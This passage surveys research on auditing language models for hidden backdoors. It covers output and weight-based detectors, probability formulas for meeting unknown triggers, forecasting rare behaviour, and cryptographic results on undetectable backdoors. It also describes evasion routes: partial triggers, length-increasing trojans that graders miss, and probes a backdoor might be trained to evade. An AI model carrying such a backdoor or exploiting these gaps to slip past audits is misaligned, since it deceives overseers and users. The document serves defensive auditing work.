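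The agents' success rate is unclear. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft's article gives no operational detection rates, false positive rates or costs. Without those rates, the agents can't be placed on an ROC curve and compared with the other detectors. Kirkwood also points out that catching experimental changes doesn't show that the method would work against someone trying to evade it.

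### What each level of access adds

An auditor with access only to outputs can compare responses and try possible triggers. ToxScreen's token search would work this way, but testing 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts would require 3.6 million responses per model, which could be too expensive through a paid service. ICLScan, which also works from outputs, tests how readily a model adopts a dummy backdoor demonstrated in the prompt. In Microsoft's comparison, it detected none of the fixed-phrase models until the researchers gave it the payload. Hughes and colleagues also mention auditors that use one language model to question another, and modified models whose answers reveal the modification under the right questioning. A model could still have a trigger even if questioning reveals nothing.

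Access to the weights lets the auditor run the model without a supplier's restrictions, start its output from unusual points and measure its attention and token probabilities. Microsoft's scanner needs this access to reconstruct triggers. An auditor can easily test a candidate trigger, so a false alarm is easier to resolve than one from a detector that gives only a suspicion score. But without a baseline, the auditor can't tell whether an odd response or a general weakness was already in the original model.

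The original weights provide that baseline. If the supplier claims to have changed nothing, any difference between the two sets of weights disproves the claim, even if the auditor can't tell what the change does. If the supplier openly fine-tuned the model, the auditor should expect differences and also needs clean fine-tunes of the same base to judge which differences are unusual. The auditor should get the original from its developer, because a supplier who hid a change could also provide a false original.

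## What passing a test can prove

One harmful answer proves that a model can give harmful answers, but no number of harmless ones can rule that out, because there are always inputs that nobody tried.

### A lower bound on the worst behaviour

Let h(x) be the probability that a model responds harmfully to input x. An evaluator tries a set of inputs S, which is a tiny part of the set X of all possible inputs, so

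max h(x) over S ≤ max h(x) over X.

The worst behaviour an evaluator finds in testing may be milder than the worst that some input could elicit. Testing more inputs can reveal worse behaviour, but it doesn't tell the evaluator how large the remaining gap is. The evaluator can't test every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests language models with a safety margin, much as engineers design buildings to bear several times the expected load. It alters a model's weights or internal activations during the test, which puts the model under more stress than any prompt could.

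The researchers used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology knowledge. They had 65 models in total: eight checkpoints from each method and one published model. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model. The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test for four of the methods. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would give about 25%.

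| Unlearning method | Before any attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who changed only the prompts would conclude that the model in the first row had lost the knowledge, but tampering restored nearly all of it. The model in the last row resisted both kinds of attack but scored only 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.8 for the original.

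On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. On 60 models, fine-tuning also did at least as well as a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute contributed and the other researchers couldn't see. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a more cautious estimate of the worst case, but the five exceptions show that it doesn't give an upper limit on what an attack can recover. All the models come from one 8-billion-parameter original, and models derived from others may behave differently.

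This evidence is less direct for hidden triggers, which Che and colleagues did not test. Fine-tuning can make almost any chat model answer harmful requests, so getting those answers after fine-tuning shows what the model could do but doesn't prove that somebody gave it a trigger.

### The chance of meeting an unknown trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can hope that some test input happens to contain it. If a share q of inputs contains the trigger, one random input misses it with probability 1 − q, and n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance that at least one contains it is therefore

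1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a trigger appears in one in a million inputs, 100,000 tests have about a 9.5% chance of finding it at least once. For a 95% chance, the formula gives n = log 0.05 / log(1 − q), or about 3/q tests, which is the rule of three again.

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Chance in 1,000 tests | Chance in 100,000 tests | Tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | 3,000 |
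| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 3 million |

The 95% is the chance that the test would include a trigger of that frequency. The chance that a model with no bad results is clean is a different number, because it also depends on how likely the model was to have a trigger in the first place.

Meeting the trigger is also not enough. The payload has to appear, with probability a, and the grader has to recognise it, with probability d. The chance of a discovery is then

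1 − (1 − q × a × d)ⁿ.

If a is 50% and d is 80%, the 9.5% falls to 3.9%, and a 95% chance takes about 7.5 million tests.

A grader can miss the effect of even a common trigger. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) studies models that respond to the word "Briefly", and to many of its synonyms, with a summary several times longer than the user requested. The summary is fluent and accurate, so a grader looking for harm or errors would pass it. An evaluator who didn't also measure length could include the trigger hundreds of times in a test without detecting the behavior.

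An auditor is more likely to activate a payload if part of the trigger is enough to set it off. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger on three families of modified models. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, a single token activated the payload about half the time. The Llama-3.1-8B models often responded to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to fragments.

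Suppose that the full trigger appears in one of a million requests and works 95% of the time, while a fragment appears in one of 10,000 and works half the time. The chance that a random request activates the payload is then

0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.0001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.000051,

and about 59,000 tests give a 95% chance of at least one activation, instead of more than 3 million.

All these figures assume that the evaluator draws test inputs independently from the same population as real inputs. Benchmarks seldom meet that assumption. For example, a set of exam questions may never mention the company whose name is the trigger, so q is zero in the test even if the name is common in real inputs.

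The formula also covers only accidental encounters with the trigger. Someone who knows the trigger can send it at any time, so even 3 million uneventful tests don't measure how easily that person could activate the payload.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Evaluators can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each query came to producing the behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. A query that the model almost always refuses may still have a p of 0.1%.

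The highest probabilities tend to rise predictably as the number of queries grows. The researchers convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ A × ψ + B.

Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of queries. For example, if the worst 1% of queries in a test have a p of at least 0.1%, and the worst 0.1% have a p of at least 1%, then −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries would have a p of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%.

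The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for planning, but with a forecast of 1%, the true value could still be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Across all the test sizes and models in the main experiment, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low.

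Most of these forecasts concern the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether any query would have a probability above one half of producing an answer with that keyword.

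Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They also warned that a test set may be too small to include the extreme cases.

That warning matters most for hidden triggers. If none of 900 queries resembles the trigger, their elicitation probabilities and the line fitted to them describe the model's untriggered behaviour. A model that answers 90% of harmful requests when the trigger is present, and almost none when it is absent, would get a reassuring forecast. The method might still reveal a fuzzy trigger if fragments of it in the sample raised some of the probabilities, but it could not predict the effect of a trigger that works only as a complete phrase and never appears in the sample.

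### What undetectability means in theory

Cryptographic research asks whether a backdoor could pass every test that an auditor has time to run. The definition comes from *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Let h be a model from honest training and h̃ a model with a backdoor. A tester D examines one model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be modified. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester,

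Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1] ≈ 0.

"Efficient" means that the detector's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. No efficient detector could then have an AUC noticeably different from 0.5.

Black-box undetectability covers testers who can only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box undetectability also covers testers who have the architecture and all the weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2022 results with its own.

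| Result | Models covered | Tester's access | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Any training procedure | Outputs only | Secure digital signatures exist |
| 2022 | A few special types, such as models trained on random features | Weights | A particular mathematical problem is hard to solve |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks that the developer obfuscates after training | Weights | One-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist |

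Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is extremely hard to understand. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers expect that both are possible, but nobody has proved that either is.

The black-box result implies that no efficient tester could find any input on which the original and modified models differ. Safety, capability and near-trigger tests would therefore give the same results for both, however many inputs the evaluator tried.

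The theorems prove that undetectable backdoors can exist under the stated assumptions, but they do not show that anyone has put one in a working language model. The modified models in earlier sections differ sharply from these theoretical cases, because fragments of their triggers activate the hidden behavior, their capability scores shift, and detectors find many of them.

Kalavasis and colleagues extend their result to language models by also assuming a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Open-weight models normally come as plain weights, without the obfuscation step, so the white-box result doesn't cover them.

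Lecture slides from MIT describe another white-box result, in which the weights of honest and modified models follow almost the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The result requires a random first layer that compresses its input, but ordinary language models begin with a learned layer. The slides also suggest removing backdoors without detecting them, by processing every model after training.

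### Whether an auditor must know the payload

Researchers who build practical detectors disagree about what an auditor needs to know. In a forum post about ToxScreen, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing its payload. They call a backdoor good if it preserves the model's capabilities and reasonable behaviour, so that it passes a regular audit.

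They point out that ordinary models already contain countless conditional behaviours. If a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish, which is technically much like a backdoor. Searching for every such condition would produce many false alarms. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so an auditor has to know what to look for.

Microsoft, by contrast, holds that useful detection must make no assumptions about the trigger or the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their scanner to meet that requirement, and its success with the fixed-phrase models is good evidence against the claim that a hidden behaviour leaves no trace. Hughes and colleagues could reply that those weren't good backdoors, but that would make their claim true by definition.

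*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner on three modified and five clean models without telling it the trigger. The scanner raised false alarms, labelling clean models "suspicious" instead of "clean" because it found anomalies in them but no action that it classified as harmful. The paper treats this small panel as development data, not as independent validation.

Using Microsoft's scanner in the insecure-code test also required some knowledge of the payload, because the researchers had to know to count security flaws. An auditor can therefore search for candidate triggers without knowing the payload, but needs some idea of which behaviours are unacceptable to judge the results. A list of such behaviours would help, but few auditors would think to include overlong summaries.

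Knowing the payload doesn't guarantee finding the trigger either. In the forum post, the best method recovered the planted trigger only 42% of the time. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop abstract, likewise reports that some techniques can flag modified models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

Operators may not need to find the trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work on linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In controlled experiments, these probes detected that a model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99, even when researchers built them from general examples that did not contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. That is a serious problem for an audit before release,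 when the probe may have nothing to detect, but an operator can keep the probe running until the trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also cautions that the probes might fail on another model family or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

### When the tested model is not the one in use

A test score applies only to the weights, settings and surrounding software that the evaluator tested, and owners often change these afterwards. Further fine-tuning can narrow a trigger or destroy its payload, and compression can change thousands of answers without lowering accuracy much.

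Such changes can matter even when they aren't malicious. Che and colleagues include two ordinary operations among their tampering attacks, pruning (which removes some of the weights) and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. The amount of unlearned knowledge these operations recovered correlated with the amount the prompt attacks recovered. They also cite a finding that unlearning can fail when the owner stores the weights with fewer bits. After any change to the weights, an evaluator should repeat the tests both with and without the trigger.

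The software around a model matters too, because applications rarely pass on a user's text unchanged. They add a template and standing instructions, insert documents, and shorten or summarise long conversations. Any of these steps can remove or alter a trigger.

An experiment posted on an online forum in July 2026 measured how often a trigger would survive. The author planted a harmless string at different places in real and synthetic conversations, processed the text as an application might, and checked whether the string was still in the final tokens. Half of the 916,200 trials were controls without the string, and none of these produced a false positive.

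| How the application shortens the text | Position of the string | Share of strings delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the beginning | Beginning | 21% |
| Drops the beginning | End | 94% |
| Keeps only recent messages | Beginning | 33% |
| Keeps only recent messages | Middle | 55% |
| Drops the end | System prompt | 97% |

When the application didn't shorten the text, the string always arrived unless it was in the output of a tool.

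No model generated any answers in this experiment, so it measures only delivery. The effect on a backdoor test is easy to calculate:

measured attack success = share delivered × attack success when delivered.

If a backdoor works 95% of the time when the model receives the trigger, but only 21% of triggers reach the model, the measured success rate is about 20%. An evaluator might wrongly conclude that the backdoor is weak or that a defence had nearly removed it.

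The percentages don't hold for every application. The experiment limited the text to between 512 and 2,048 tokens, which is very short for a current system, and the author chose where to put the trigger string. With a longer limit, fewer triggers would disappear. A summary could also remove a trigger's exact words but keep their meaning, which would disable a trigger that depends on a fixed phrase but perhaps not one based on a topic.

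An application can also supply a trigger that no user typed, for instance by adding the current date or retrieving a document that contains the trigger. In the experiments with GPT-4o, a system prompt that asked for Python formatting was enough to bring out misaligned answers. Added text can also affect clean behaviour. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) examines how context that offers no evidence about a question makes language models perform worse. A capability score measured on questions alone may therefore be too high for an application that adds a lot of text.

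Evaluators should therefore test the model both directly and through the application, and record the exact tokens it receives. In the encounter formula, q should be the share of inputs that contain the trigger when they reach the model, which may be higher or lower than the share that contained it when users typed them.
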